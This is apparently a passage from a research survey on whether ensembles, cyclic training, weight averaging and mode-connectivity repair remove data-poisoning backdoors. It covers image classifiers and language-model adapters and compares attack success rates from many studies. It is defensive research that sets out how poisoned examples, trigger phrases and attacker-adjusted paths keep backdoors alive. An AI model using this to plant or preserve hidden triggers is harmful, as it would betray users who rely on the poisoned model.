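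Even here, a vote might not help much. With 22 poisoned examples, the three adapters resisted the trigger on 31% of prompts on average. A hard vote resists only when at least two of the three adapters resist on the same prompt, which can happen on at most 47% of prompts. The attack would therefore succeed on at least 53% of prompts, and on more if the adapters resisted on different prompts.

Seeds also disagree only within a narrow range of poisoned example counts, and an attacker who can add ten more examples gets past it. On a larger model from the same family, the attack worked 58% of the time with five poisoned examples and almost always with 15.

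A backdoor can be strong even at a very low poison rate, because the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), about 250 poisoned documents compromised language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to a similar degree, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, found much the same for models that learn to match images with captions. An attack with 300 poisoned examples worked as well in a dataset of 3 million examples as in one of 50,000, but an attack with 75 weakened once the dataset reached 2 million.

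The type of trigger also matters. Tajalli and colleagues repeated their attacks at a poison rate of 0.3%, which is 150 images on CIFAR-10 but fewer than 30 on Imagenette. The BadNets patch still succeeded on 100% of triggered CIFAR-10 images and 87% of triggered Imagenette images. The success rate of BppAttack, whose trigger is hard to see, fell to 1% on Imagenette, which leaves almost no backdoor for voting to remove. Voting can help more against attacks of intermediate strength, such as Blend, which succeeded 74% of the time on Imagenette. However, the seed test described at the start of this section used the 5% rate, at which the three attacks were much stronger.

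Changing the architecture can make a larger difference than changing the seed. Truong and colleagues fine-tuned three architectures pretrained on clean ImageNet photographs. On CIFAR-10, a black-square trigger succeeded on 74%, 74% and 67% of triggered images, while a faint pattern spread over the whole image succeeded on 55%, 6% and 16%. If the three networks voted, the faint pattern could win a majority on at most 22% of images, because every majority would have to include at least one of the two resistant networks. The black square would win a majority on at least 57%. These bounds are calculated from the separate success rates, since Truong and colleagues did not combine the networks. Tajalli and colleagues similarly found that two attacks with nearly invisible triggers, including BppAttack, worked well on convolutional networks but lost much of their effect on a transformer, which has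 a very different architecture.

Networks can also learn different parts of the same trigger. Lelle's adapters for the Qwen family of language models responded to any mention of an RFC (a type of internet standards document), while those for the Llama family responded to the word "per" at the start of the prompt. The attacker's full phrase contains both, so a Qwen and Llama ensemble would probably still agree on it. A defender who tests the ensemble with only part of the phrase would see the models disagree.

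Small networks are a less certain exception. Carlini and Terzis found that their attack sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on a small model, and voting could exploit that variation. Lelle, by contrast, found that adapters with half the usual capacity followed the trigger only 53% of the time with 25 poisoned examples, but the attack's success rate varied little from seed to seed. Limited capacity had weakened the backdoor in all of them, while clean accuracy stayed about the same.

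*Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (2021) studies an attacker who tampers with a pre-trained model that others later fine-tune, so the poison is in the starting weights and not in the victim's data. The attacker ties the trigger to a fixed internal representation instead of a label. The paper reports that the attack succeeds close to 100% of the time in most cases, but the label it produces varies with the fine-tuning seed. Ensemble members fine-tuned from the same tampered model could therefore all respond to the trigger and still vote for different labels.

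## Does more diversity among the networks help?

More diversity helps only if it changes how the networks respond to the trigger. Several methods make the networks in an ensemble differ more, but most are designed to improve accuracy on ordinary images, and the extra disagreement may not extend to images containing the trigger.

### Which features the members rely on

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built artificial datasets in which they controlled how simple each feature was and how well it predicted the label. They trained ensembles on two of these datasets.

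In one dataset, many features were equally simple and each predicted the label perfectly. Ensemble members with different starting weights came to rely on different features. A single network reached about 75% accuracy, and ensembles of five and ten improved on that by roughly 15% and 20%. In the other dataset, one feature was simpler than the rest but predicted the label correctly only 75% of the time, while the harder features were always right. Every member relied on the simple feature and misclassified the same inputs, so ensembles of three, five and ten all stayed at 75%.

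Different seeds can therefore lead ensemble members to learn different features when several are similarly difficult, but they do little when one feature is much easier than the others. A white square in a fixed corner is probably much easier to learn than the other features, though Shah and colleagues did not test backdoors.

Changing the architecture did not help in their experiments either. They stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four well-known architectures all learned to use the digit alone. Swapping the photographs at random had no effect on the networks' outputs, although one of the four could tell cars from trucks 95.4% of the time when it had only the photographs.

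### Digits on misleading backgrounds

The closest controlled test of deep ensembles against a shortcut appears to be a TU Delft bachelor's thesis, *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Hidayat, 2026). Hidayat placed black silhouettes of handwritten digits on CIFAR-10 photographs. Each of the ten digits had a separate set of N photographs, so a network could label every training image correctly either by reading the digit or by recognising the background.

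N controls how hard the shortcut is to learn. A network needs to memorise only ten photographs when N = 1, but 640 when N = 64. Hidayat trained ensembles of up to eight members from different seeds and averaged their probabilities. The main experiments used LeNet, a small network with about 62,000 weights, and each result is an average over 20 runs.

In the main test, Hidayat kept the backgrounds but shuffled which digit each set went with, so a network relying on the background would usually give the wrong label. Another test used photographs that were not in the training data. The table shows accuracy for a single network and for eight.

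| Training loss | Test backgrounds | N | One network | Eight members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Misleading | 4 | 37.5% | 42.1% |
| Squared error | Misleading | 8 | 71.3% | 88.4% |
| Squared error | New | 4 | 45.7% | 67.6% |
| Cross-entropy | Misleading | 8 | about 38% | about 37% |

On misleading backgrounds, the ensemble helped most at N = 8, where it raised accuracy by 17.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.4 to 26.8). Most of that gain came from adding the second member. The share of predictions that matched the background's label fell from 26.9% to 16.3%. Some of those matches must be correct answers, because the ensemble's accuracy (88.4%) and its match rate (16.3%) add up to more than 100%. The shuffle must therefore have left some digits on their own backgrounds, as a random shuffle of ten sets does for one digit on average. If it did so for one digit here,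 even a perfect classifier would match the background's label about 10% of the time, and the ensemble removed a larger share of the real shortcut than the raw figures indicate.

At small N, nearly all predictions followed the background, whatever the size of the ensemble. At N = 32 and above, a single network was already more than 91% accurate, so there was little to gain. Hidayat also drew random groups of two and four members from each ensemble of eight. Accuracy varied most from group to group at intermediate N, which is also where ensembles helped most. There, the seed decided whether a member followed the background, so the other members could outvote one that did. They could not do so at small N, because every member followed the background.

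The result depends heavily on the training loss. When cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, replaced squared error, the largest gain on misleading backgrounds was only 5.3 points (interval 0.3 to 9.9), at N = 16. The cross-entropy figures in the table come from subtracting the gaps that Hidayat reports between the two losses. They imply that an ensemble of eight networks did no better than a single network at N = 8, where the squared-error ensemble had its largest gain on the same test.

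Hidayat also asked whether the same number of weights would work better in one larger network. At N = 16, a single network with 369,000 weights was 25.4 points more accurate on misleading backgrounds than two smaller ones with 349,000 in total. The interval is wide, from 7.4 to 42.5 points, and the comparison leaves out runs that failed to learn the training task. Size alone is not a defence, though. At N = 8, the larger single network scored 26.6% and one of the two smaller networks scored 13.0%, both far below LeNet's 71.3%. A network with more capacity can memorise more backgrounds before reading the digit becomes easier.

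### How a trigger differs from a background

The corner patch resembles a background with N = 1. It is one fixed pattern that goes with one label, so a network has very little to memorise. Judging by this comparison alone, an ensemble should fail against the patch.

However, Hidayat's backgrounds appear in every training image, and a network can fit all the labels without learning to recognise digits. In the CIFAR-10 example, the white square appears in only 1% of the images, so the network still has to learn what dogs and ships look like to label the other 99%. Each member therefore has the correct features available when it classifies a dog image containing the square.

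The 500 poisoned images also train the network to follow the square trigger when it conflicts with those features, because their labels always match the trigger and never the rest of the picture. Hidayat's training set never shows a digit on the wrong background, so nothing in it determines which of the two the network should follow. This difference probably makes a relabelled trigger harder to outvote than a background of similar simplicity. Clean-label poisons are closer to Hidayat's setting, because the trigger and the true features indicate the same label throughout training.

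The backdoor equivalent of N = 8 would be a trigger that networks learn with some seeds but not others. Lelle's language-model adapters came close to this with about 20 poisoned examples, but a few more examples removed the difference between seeds. These comparisons are inferences, since Hidayat did not plant a backdoor.

### Why pushing networks apart can make them worse

If different seeds do not produce enough diversity, a defender could add a term to the training loss that rewards members for making different predictions. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023), Abe, Buchanan and colleagues tested four such terms on 574 ensembles, most with four members.

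The effect depended on the size of the networks. For small ones, including LeNet, encouraging diversity improved accuracy in 73% of 86 ensembles. For large ones, such as the 18-layer ResNet that many backdoor experiments use, it lowered accuracy in 61% of 134 ensembles and made no clear difference in another 29%. On ImageNet, an ensemble of three ResNets scored 71.5% with no term encouraging diversity, 71.1% with a moderate one and 70.2% with a strong one. Penalising diversity instead left 74% of 149 large ensembles at least as accurate as before.

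Abe and colleagues explain this by splitting the ensemble's loss into two parts:

loss of the ensemble = average loss of its members − diversity

Diversity here is the average loss of the ensemble's members minus the loss of their averaged prediction. It is zero when all members give the same probabilities. Increasing diversity lowers the ensemble's loss only if the members' average loss rises by less than diversity does.

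Large networks are already confident and correct on most images. Suppose four members each give the right class a probability of 0.99. They can differ more only if at least one becomes less sure. If one drops to 0.50, the ensemble becomes more diverse, but the average falls to 0.87 and the loss rises. A training term that encourages diversity cannot act only on future mistakes, because that would require knowing in advance where they will occur. Abe and colleagues found that an ordinary ensemble would have correctly classified most of the test images on which the members' predictions had moved furthest apart.

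The same term would apply equally to the 500 altered images and the clean ones in a poisoned dataset. It might lower some members' confidence in "airplane" on the altered images, but the rest of the loss would pull every member back towards the attacker's label, and most of the harm would be to predictions on the clean images. This is a prediction, because Abe and colleagues measured accuracy and confidence rather than attack success. They also left out methods that diversify the networks' internal features instead of their outputs.

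### Training members to use different features

A more targeted approach is to make the members agree on the training data but disagree elsewhere. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) illustrates this with a training set in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. One classifier could learn to recognise the animals and another the backgrounds, and both would classify this data perfectly, but they would disagree on a picture of a cow in the desert.

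Their method trains one network with several output layers, called heads. Each head has to fit the training labels. Training also makes the heads' predictions on unlabelled images, such as cows on sand, as statistically independent of each other as possible. The user then labels a few images on which the heads disagree and keeps the head that gets the most right.

Lee and colleagues tested this on photographs in which water birds always appeared over water and land birds over land. They measured accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background. An ordinary ensemble of two scored 34.8%, and their method scored 82.4%. Labelling a few images and picking the better member of an ordinary ensemble gave only 36.0%, because both members had learned much the same thing.

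Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train separate networks one after another. With two classes, 0 and 1, they add this penalty to the second network's loss for each unlabelled input:

−log( p₁(0) · p₂(1) + p₁(1) · p₂(0) )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two networks assign. The penalty is close to zero if the networks confidently choose opposite labels and large if they confidently choose the same one. In one test, each digit had its own colour during training and a random colour afterwards. An ordinary network scored 12.3%, little better than guessing among ten digits, while the better of the two networks trained to disagree scored 90.2%.

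Both methods need unlabelled inputs on which the shortcut and the true feature conflict. Pagliardini and colleagues prove that their method finds the alternative feature in a simple case with two features, such as colour and shape. Their proof requires inputs that combine the two features in new ways. In a test that paired digits with cars and trucks, accuracy rose from 50% to 73.3% when the unlabelled images came from the test distribution, but only to 58.0% when the images showed other objects, such as frogs and cats.

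For a backdoor, the conflicting inputs are images containing the trigger, such as a dog with a white square. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot make these images on purpose, and a defender who knows it could search the training set for the square and delete the poisoned images. Triggered images might still appear in unlabelled data that the defender collects after deployment, if the attacker has begun to use the backdoor.

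Even then, relabelled poison leaves less room for disagreement than the cows and camels do. Lee and colleagues note that the heads in their method stay alike if only one function can fit the training data well. A head that ignores the white square gets 500 training images wrong unless it memorises them one by one. With clean-label poison, a head can fit every label without using the trigger, so these methods may work better there. The main experiments in both papers test shortcuts such as colours and backgrounds, not backdoors.

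In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) trained each new member on features that earlier members did not use, and found that this made the models more robust to random noise. This approach is difficult to use against a backdoor because a backdoored network uses both the trigger and the ordinary features of dogs and ships. A second network that avoided everything the first one uses would lose the useful features too.

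### A version that researchers have tested on backdoors

A defence called CBD avoids this difficulty by stopping the first network's training early. Since networks usually learn triggers quickly, a few epochs should produce a network that has learned the backdoor and little else. CBD then trains a second network to be as independent of the first as possible, and uses only the second to make predictions.

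Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, compared CBD with other defences, mostly at a 10% poison rate. On CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer ResNet, all six attacks they tried succeeded on more than 99.9% of triggered images without a defence. The table shows CBD's results.

| Attack | Attack success with CBD | Clean accuracy without CBD | Clean accuracy with CBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (small patch) | 1.5% | 93.8% | 88.2% |
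| Trojan (computed patch) | 1.9% | 93.6% | 91.4% |
| Blend (faint overlay) | 5.8% | 94.0% | 86.3% |
| CLB (clean-label) | 0.2% | 94.3% | 92.8% |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 32.7% | 93.4% | 88.5% |
| IAB (a different trigger for each image) | 69.1% | 93.6% | 92.4% |

Forcing a second network to differ from the first can therefore remove a backdoor that nearly every ordinarily trained network would learn, but it doesn't do so reliably. On a smaller network, the Blend attack still succeeded 85% of the time. The second network also lost one to eight percentage points of accuracy on clean data.

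Zhao and Wressnegger's own defence uses a backdoored network in the opposite way. They train one to respond to the trigger as strongly as possible, use it to identify the poisoned training images, discard those images and train a new network on the rest. In their main experiments this kept attack success below 2% with little loss of accuracy. Both defences use a deliberately backdoored network to identify what the final network should not learn, whereas a deep ensemble would count its prediction in the vote.

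### Mixing architectures

An ensemble can also combine different architectures, which adds diversity without making any member worse. Abe and colleagues built more than 1,000 such ensembles from 31 architectures on CIFAR-10 and 92 on ImageNet. Among ensembles whose members were equally good on average, those with mixed architectures did slightly better. Choosing stronger networks helped much more, even though stronger networks make more similar predictions. These results are for images without triggers.

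Mixing architectures helps against a trigger only if some of them fail to learn it, as happened with the faint pattern in Truong and colleagues' experiments. But when Zhao and Wressnegger trained five convolutional architectures on poisoned CIFAR-10 data without a defence, each of the six attacks succeeded on at least 94% of triggered images in every architecture.

They did not combine the networks, but their figures limit what a hard vote could have achieved. WaNet had the weakest result, failing on 6.0% of triggered images with one architecture and on 1.8%, 1.5%, 0.7% and 0.1% with the others. To deny the attacker a majority, at least three of the five networks must resist on the same image, including at least two of the last four. Those four failure rates add up to about 4%, so two of these networks can resist together on at most about 2% of images. If all five networks faced the same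 triggered images, the attack would have won a majority on at least about 98% of them.

All five are convolutional networks. An ensemble that also included transformers might better resist the two nearly invisible triggers that Tajalli and colleagues found much weaker on a transformer. There seems to be no published test of such an ensemble trained on one poisoned dataset. An attacker can also prepare for a mixture of architectures. *Sleeper Agent* (2021) describes poisoned images that were designed using several architectures at once and were highly effective on a range of networks.

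### Does uncertainty at least give a warning?

An ensemble that gives the wrong label might still be useful if it were visibly unsure. A system could then pass the image to a person instead of acting on the prediction. Entropy is a common measure of this uncertainty. It is 0 bits when an ensemble is certain and 1 bit when it is evenly split between two classes. It has two sources:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members + disagreement between them

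Suppose five members classify a triggered image in a two-class problem. Those that follow the trigger give the attacker's class a probability of 0.99, and those that resist it give 0.01. If four follow the trigger and one resists, the attacker wins the vote, but the average probability is only 0.79 and the entropy is 0.73 bits, high enough to give the defender a clear warning. If all five follow it, the average is 0.99 and the entropy drops to 0.08 bits, so the ensemble looks as certain as it does on an easy clean image.

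The warning therefore depends on at least one member not responding to the trigger, or on the members that do respond having low confidence in their predictions. It could be valuable against faint triggers, very small amounts of poison, or attacks that work on only some of the architectures, but it would disappear if every member responded to the patch with high confidence. A defender also has to tolerate false alarms, since networks disagree about many clean images. Networks from different suppliers may give a more useful signal, because some of them may not have been trained on the poisoned data.

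In Shah and colleagues' experiments with their own shortcuts, networks that relied on the simplest feature stayed confident even when several other features contradicted it. The members may therefore stay confident even though the dog is still visible under the white square.

Deep ensembles can be overconfident even without a backdoor. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles of four networks on five of the CIFAR-10 classes and tested them on images from CIFAR-100. The ordinary ensembles often gave their chosen class a probability above 0.9, although many of the images showed things absent from their training data. Training the members to disagree on images from the other five CIFAR-10 classes brought most of these probabilities below 0.7. Accuracy on the original five classes was 91.2%, compared with 92% for the ordinary ensembles.

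A triggered image is a harder case because it is familiar. Each member has trained on 500 images with the same square and the same label. Zhao and Wressnegger found that, after ordinary training, most of the training images with the lowest loss were poisoned, so the network was especially confident in the attacker's label. Adding the trigger could therefore make an ensemble more confident. For example, the members might split between "dog" and "cat" on a blurred photograph, but all predict "airplane" once the square is added to the corner.

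## Does cyclic training escape a backdoor?

Cyclic training probably doesn't escape a backdoor if the cycles run on the poisoned data. All members of a fast geometric ensemble come from one network that has already done most of its training on that data, and each new member trains on it again. A cyclic learning rate can remove a backdoor from a network, but the experiments where this worked used clean images.

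### How FGE collects its members

FGE begins with ordinary training for about 80% of the budget. Garipov and colleagues used a budget of 200 epochs for VGG-16, so on poisoned data the network would see each altered image about 160 times before the first cycle. A network can often learn a strong trigger after seeing each altered image only about twice.

Then the learning rate starts to cycle. Write α₁ for its highest value, α₂ for its lowest, c for the number of batches in a cycle and t for the fraction of the current cycle that is over. For batch number i, t = (mod(i − 1, c) + 1)/c, and the rate is

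(1 − 2t) α₁ + 2t α₂ for 0 < t ≤ ½

(2 − 2t) α₂ + (2t − 1) α₁ for ½ < t ≤ 1

The learning rate falls linearly during the first half of each cycle and rises back during the second. The program saves a copy of the weights at the midpoint (t = ½), when the rate is lowest, and training continues from there. The ensemble then averages the predicted probabilities of the saved copies. For VGG-16, each cycle lasted two epochs, the rate ranged from α₁ = 0.01 down to α₂ = 0.0005, and the ensemble had 22 members. For the 164-layer ResNet, each cycle lasted four epochs and the ensemble had six members.

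While the learning rate is high, the weights take large steps and the test error rises. As the rate falls, the weights settle at a nearby point where the error is low again. In the 164-layer ResNet, two successive copies saved at these points were about 7 units apart in weight space, compared with about 40 for two members of a snapshot ensemble.

This schedule treats poisoned and clean images alike. Between one VGG-16 member and the next, the network goes through the whole training set twice more, including the 500 images with the white square. Suppose a member had lost the backdoor and gave "airplane" a probability of only 0.01 on each of those images. Each image would have a loss of 4.6, and together they would add 0.046 to the average loss over 50,000 images. That is a small addition, but all 500 images push the weights towards the same simple rule in every epoch.

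### Snapshot ensembles and weight averaging

In the snapshot ensembles of Huang and colleagues, the rate follows half a cosine wave within each cycle:

rate = (α₀/2) (1 + cos πt)

Here α₀ is the highest learning rate. The cycles start at the beginning of training, so the first snapshot comes after about 40 epochs instead of 160. The jumps in the rate between cycles are also much larger than in FGE, so the network has more opportunity to lose what it has learned.

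Even so, a snapshot ensemble is unlikely to do better than a deep ensemble against a backdoor. Imagine the most favourable case, in which each jump wipes the network completely. Every snapshot would then be a new network trained for 40 epochs on the same poisoned data, and networks trained from new seeds usually learn a strong trigger. (This argument is an inference and would not cover triggers that a network learns only after 40 epochs.)

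Wang (2021), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness for Free with Snapshot Ensemble*, tested a simplified snapshot ensemble as a defence. This method saves the weights from the last few iterations of one run, without any cycles. The ensemble was more accurate than a single network on adversarial examples, but the training data were clean, so the result has little bearing on poisoning.

*Stochastic weight averaging* also gathers weights from one run, but it averages the weights themselves instead of the predictions:

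w̄ = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K) / K

Averaging the weights of several networks produces a single network, which takes no more compute to run than any one of them. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) found in *Deep Ensembles* that averaging the weights from the last few epochs of each run improved accuracy on top of the gain from combining independent runs.

Weight averaging combines the copies into one network, so they can no longer vote against a backdoor. In a linear model, averaging the weights gives the same scores as averaging the predictions, so a response to the trigger that every copy shares is fully preserved. Deep networks are not linear, but copies from the end of one training run have weights that are close together, where a linear approximation is most accurate. The outcome could be different for networks from different sources, which may not share the response.

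### Why copies from one run are alike

Fort and colleagues compared copies of a network saved during one training run with networks that started from different random weights. On CIFAR-10, the copies from one run mostly gave the same labels. Networks with different starting weights disagreed far more often, and their weight vectors were almost at right angles.

They also took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested them on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of CIFAR-10's ten classes. For each method of producing a five-member ensemble, they measured how far the members' predicted probabilities were from the average prediction. The measure is zero when all members agree exactly.

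| Where the members came from | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Independent runs | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one trained network | 0.155 |
| Copies from one run | 0.153 |
| Random weights based on the main directions of recent movement | 0.087 |
| Random weights based on each weight's own recent spread | 0.034 |

Fort and colleagues also tested longer cycles, training for three cycles of 50 epochs each, much like a snapshot ensemble. On both CIFAR datasets, the members were still clearly less diverse than independently trained networks, apparently because they shared their starting weights.

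Fort and colleagues varied the starting weights and the order of the images separately. The starting weights caused more of the disagreement, while the order mattered more at high learning rates. Two FGE members share the same starting weights and the first 80% of the image order. They differ only in the batches between the two saves, and the high learning rates in the cycle increase the effect of those batches.

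These measurements all come from networks trained on clean data. The networks' predictions on the house numbers differ because none of them was trained on such images. Backdoored FGE members have all learned the same answer for triggered images, so there is no obvious reason for their predictions to differ much when an image contains the white square.

### What a low-loss path is

Mode connectivity, the finding behind FGE, concerns two networks that have finished training. Call their weights w₁ and w₂. One simple way to join them is a *Bezier curve*:

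φ(t) = (1 − t)² w₁ + 2t(1 − t) θ + t² w₂, for t from 0 to 1

The curve starts at w₁ and ends at w₂, and a third set of weights, θ, pulls it away from the straight line between them. To fit the curve, a program picks a random t, builds the network φ(t), measures its loss on a batch of images and adjusts θ to reduce that loss, leaving both ends fixed. After many repetitions, nearly every network on the curve has a low loss. θ contributes a good deal even close to one end. At t = 0.1, the network is 81% w₁, 18% θ and 1% w₂.

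Networks along such a path differ from each other. On CIFAR-100, Garipov and colleagues made an ensemble of a 164-layer ResNet at one end of a path and the network 40% of the way along. It was as accurate as an ensemble of the networks at the two ends.

The loss along such a path is low only on the kind of images used to fit it. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) trained one network on CIFAR-10 images with a small box whose position gave away the label, and another on the same images without boxes. Although only the first network relied on the box, a curved path joined the two with no rise in the loss. The loss did rise along a straight line between them.

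So a network can, in principle, move from using a shortcut to ignoring it without passing through a region of high loss. The remaining question is whether anything in the training data pushes it that way.

### Repairing two backdoored networks with clean images

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, used a path between two backdoored networks to repair them. They put a white block in the bottom-right corner of 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, changed those images' labels to one target class, and trained two VGG networks on the result. The networks had clean error rates of 15% and 13%, compared with 12% for one trained on unpoisoned data, and the attack almost always worked on both.

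Zhao and colleagues then joined the two networks with a Bezier curve and fitted θ for 100 epochs, using between 50 and 2,500 clean images from the test set. The table compares the network at t = 0.1 with other ways of using the same images. They measured all the figures on 5,000 different test images.

| Method | Clean accuracy (2,500 images) | Attack success (2,500 images) | Clean accuracy (50 images) | Attack success (50 images) |
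|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path, at t = 0.1 | 88% | 1.1% | 63% | 2.5% |
| Fine-tuning a backdoored network | 84% | 1.5% | 46% | 2.8% |
| Training a new network | 50% | 0.4% | 20% | 2.1% |
| Removing filters, then fine-tuning | 88% | 43% | 81% | 82% |

Most networks between t = 0.1 and t = 0.9 resisted the trigger and recovered the right answer. Away from the ends of the path, the error on triggered images, measured against their true labels, followed much the same curve as the error on clean images. The method worked as well when one network was trained on data with 10% poison and the other on data with 30%. When only one backdoored network was available, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a copy on clean images and fitted a path between the copy and the original.

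Plain fine-tuning, which uses no path, reduced attack success to 1.5%, so in this experiment the clean images accounted for most of the reduction and the path mainly preserved accuracy. In another experiment, which used a ResNet trained on house numbers and 250 clean images, both methods reached 89% clean accuracy, but the attack still succeeded 63% of the time after fine-tuning and only 4.3% of the time on the path. When clean images guide training, the way the weights move evidently also affects whether the backdoor survives.

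As a control, Zhao and colleagues added random noise to each weight, with a standard deviation equal to the difference between the two end networks at that weight. The noisy VGG networks classified only 21% to 24% of clean images correctly, and the attack succeeded on 91% to 97% of triggered ones. Among 1,000 noisy versions of one backdoored network, they also found low clean accuracy and high attack success, so a random change of this size is very unlikely to produce a good network.

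The control shows that distance alone does not repair a network, but it is weaker evidence that the networks still recognised the trigger. When Zhao and colleagues did the same to a ResNet on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell to 10% or 12%, about chance level, while attack success was 95% and 97%. A broken network that gives nearly every image the attacker's label would produce the same figures.

The 10% poison rate may also make the clean-data methods look more effective than they would at lower rates. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023) reports that fine-tuning becomes an unreliable defence at low poison rates. It argues that the network's internal representations of triggered images are then entangled with those of the target class, and that ordinary fine-tuning does not separate them. The example with 500 altered images, a 1% poison rate, could therefore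 be harder to repair than these experiments suggest.

### The same kind of path, fitted on poisoned data

Zhao and colleagues also considered an attacker who expects this defence. The attacker trains two networks on poisoned data, then uses the same data to fit a path between them, adjusting the two end networks along with θ. The attack failed on fewer than 5% of test inputs at every point on the resulting path.

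The attacker releases only the two end networks. A defender joined them with a new path fitted on 2,500 clean images, and the network at t = 0.27 had 90% clean accuracy and 3.8% attack success. Adjusting the end networks helped the attacker a little, since the repaired stretch of the path was shorter than before, from roughly t = 0.25 to t = 0.75.

Both paths connect the same two networks, but one is backdoored along its whole length and the other is clean for about half of it. They differ because they were fitted to different images. Following a low-loss path through weight space therefore does not remove a backdoor if the loss includes the poisoned images.

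The voting bound implies that a hard-voting ensemble of networks along the poisoned path would still leave attack success above 90%, though Zhao and colleagues did not test this. They did build ensembles from their paths to resist adversarial examples, but these helped little.

FGE on poisoned data looks much more like the attacker's path than the defender's, because it moves through a region of low training loss, and that loss includes the altered images. This comparison is an inference, since FGE takes its own steps instead of fitting a curve between two trained networks.

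### Can the learning-rate cycles remove a backdoor by themselves?

Cyclic training might escape a backdoor. Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, repaired backdoored networks with a learning rate that rises and falls, much as in FGE. The rate cycled between 0.0003 and 0.1 for the first ten epochs, and its peak was 0.001 after that. A high rate makes the network forget the trigger, while a low one preserves its accuracy on ordinary images.

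In an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with a 10% poison rate, cyclic training on a clean version of the training set reduced the success rate of the Blend attack from 99.8% to 8.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same clean images left it at 97.8% after 100 epochs, so clean data without cyclic training are not always enough to remove a backdoor.

FGE's cycles are much gentler, though. Sha and colleagues trained their networks at a learning rate of 0.001, so their peak of 0.1 was a hundred times higher. In Garipov and colleagues' experiments, the peak was half the original training rate for ResNets and a fifth of it for VGG-16. An FGE built this way never disturbs the weights as strongly as the early epochs in which the network learned the trigger. The size of the peak matters when clean data are scarce. With only a tenth of the clean images, a peak of 0.1 left the Blend attack's success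 rate at 98.8% on CIFAR-100, while a peak of 0.3 cut it to 0.4% but lowered accuracy somewhat.

*Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) describes a similar effect in language models that a victim fine-tunes to classify text. Higher learning rates during fine-tuning reduced the success rates of two earlier attacks to below 50%. The paper's own attack survived until the learning rate was so high that training no longer worked, so an attacker who controls the starting weights can design a backdoor to withstand high learning rates.

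The larger problem is that FGE has no phase of training on clean data alone. Sha and colleagues took a repaired network whose BadNets backdoor worked 7.3% of the time and retrained it on data that was 10% poisoned. Attack success returned to 93.5% within two epochs, whereas a network that had never had the backdoor took seven epochs to reach that rate. In FGE with four-epoch cycles, two epochs pass between the peak of the learning rate and the next saved copy, so a backdoor lost at the peak could return before the copy is saved.

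A backdoor that has been removed can return after training on far less poison than the original attack used. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, repaired backdoored networks with several published methods and then trained each one for five epochs on 1,000 images. These included less than 1% as many poisoned images as the original attack, or fewer than 25 for CIFAR-10 at a 5% poison rate. Attack success then rose by an average of about 82 and 85 percentage points for two of the strongest repair methods. The same training barely raised attack success in networks that had never been backdoored. An FGE trains on all the poisoned images in every epoch, so a lost backdoor has many more chances to return.

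The repair lasted when Min and colleagues fine-tuned the network on triggered images with their correct labels. Average attack success on an 18-layer ResNet was only 2.2% even after the extra poisoned training. Only a defender who knows the trigger can do this. Their own method uses reconstructed triggered images instead of real ones, and kept the average at 4.6% in the same test.

They also mixed the weights of each repaired network with those of the backdoored original, in varying proportions. For most repair methods, attack success rose above 20% at some proportions where the original made up more than half of the mix. This suggests that stochastic weight averaging could bring a backdoor back if a few copies from a run had lost it but most still had it.

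### Why continued training can keep a shortcut

Lubana and colleagues ran box experiments that help explain why a shortcut survives further training. They call two networks *mechanistically similar* if the same changes to the input leave both unaffected. For instance, two networks with different weights are similar in this sense if moving the box changes neither network's answer but swapping the picture changes both.

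The researchers trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 with a box in 60% to 90% of the images, then fine-tuned them on 2,500 images that had no boxes. To see what the networks relied on afterwards, they kept the box and replaced the picture behind it with a random one. A network that ignores boxes should predict the box's label about 10% of the time.

| Share of training images with a box | Fine-tuning | Accuracy without boxes | Follows the box over a random picture |
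|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Medium learning rate | 75.7% | 83.4% |
| 60% | Small learning rate | 75.8% | 90.1% |
| 90% | Medium learning rate | 67.2% | 46.6% |
| 90% | Small learning rate | 64.7% | 90.7% |

These networks have good accuracy on images without boxes, but most still classify by the box when there is one. Relying on boxes doesn't increase the loss on images that have none, so those images don't train the network to stop. Training can reduce the loss by improving how the network recognises what is pictured, without changing its response to boxes.

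After fine-tuning at a small or medium learning rate, a straight line of low loss usually joined the new weights to the old ones, and both networks reacted to the box in the same way. Fine-tuning at a large rate removed both the low-loss line and the dependence on the box. From this, Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks rely on different features if no straight low-loss line can join them, even after their neurons are reordered to match.

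They turned this into a repair method that moves the weights until the straight line from the original weights crosses a region of high loss, and trains the network to represent images similarly with or without boxes. With boxes in 60% of the training images, the repaired network followed the box on a random picture only 8.8% of the time. But the method needs one set of images with the shortcut and another without it, so the defender has to know what the shortcut is.

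Garipov and colleagues designed FGE to take small steps and stay where the error is low. This is a sensible way to keep every member accurate, but it probably also preserves whatever the first member relied on. The networks in the box experiments at least had only box-free images to learn from, whereas when an FGE is trained on poisoned data, following the trigger still lowers its training loss.

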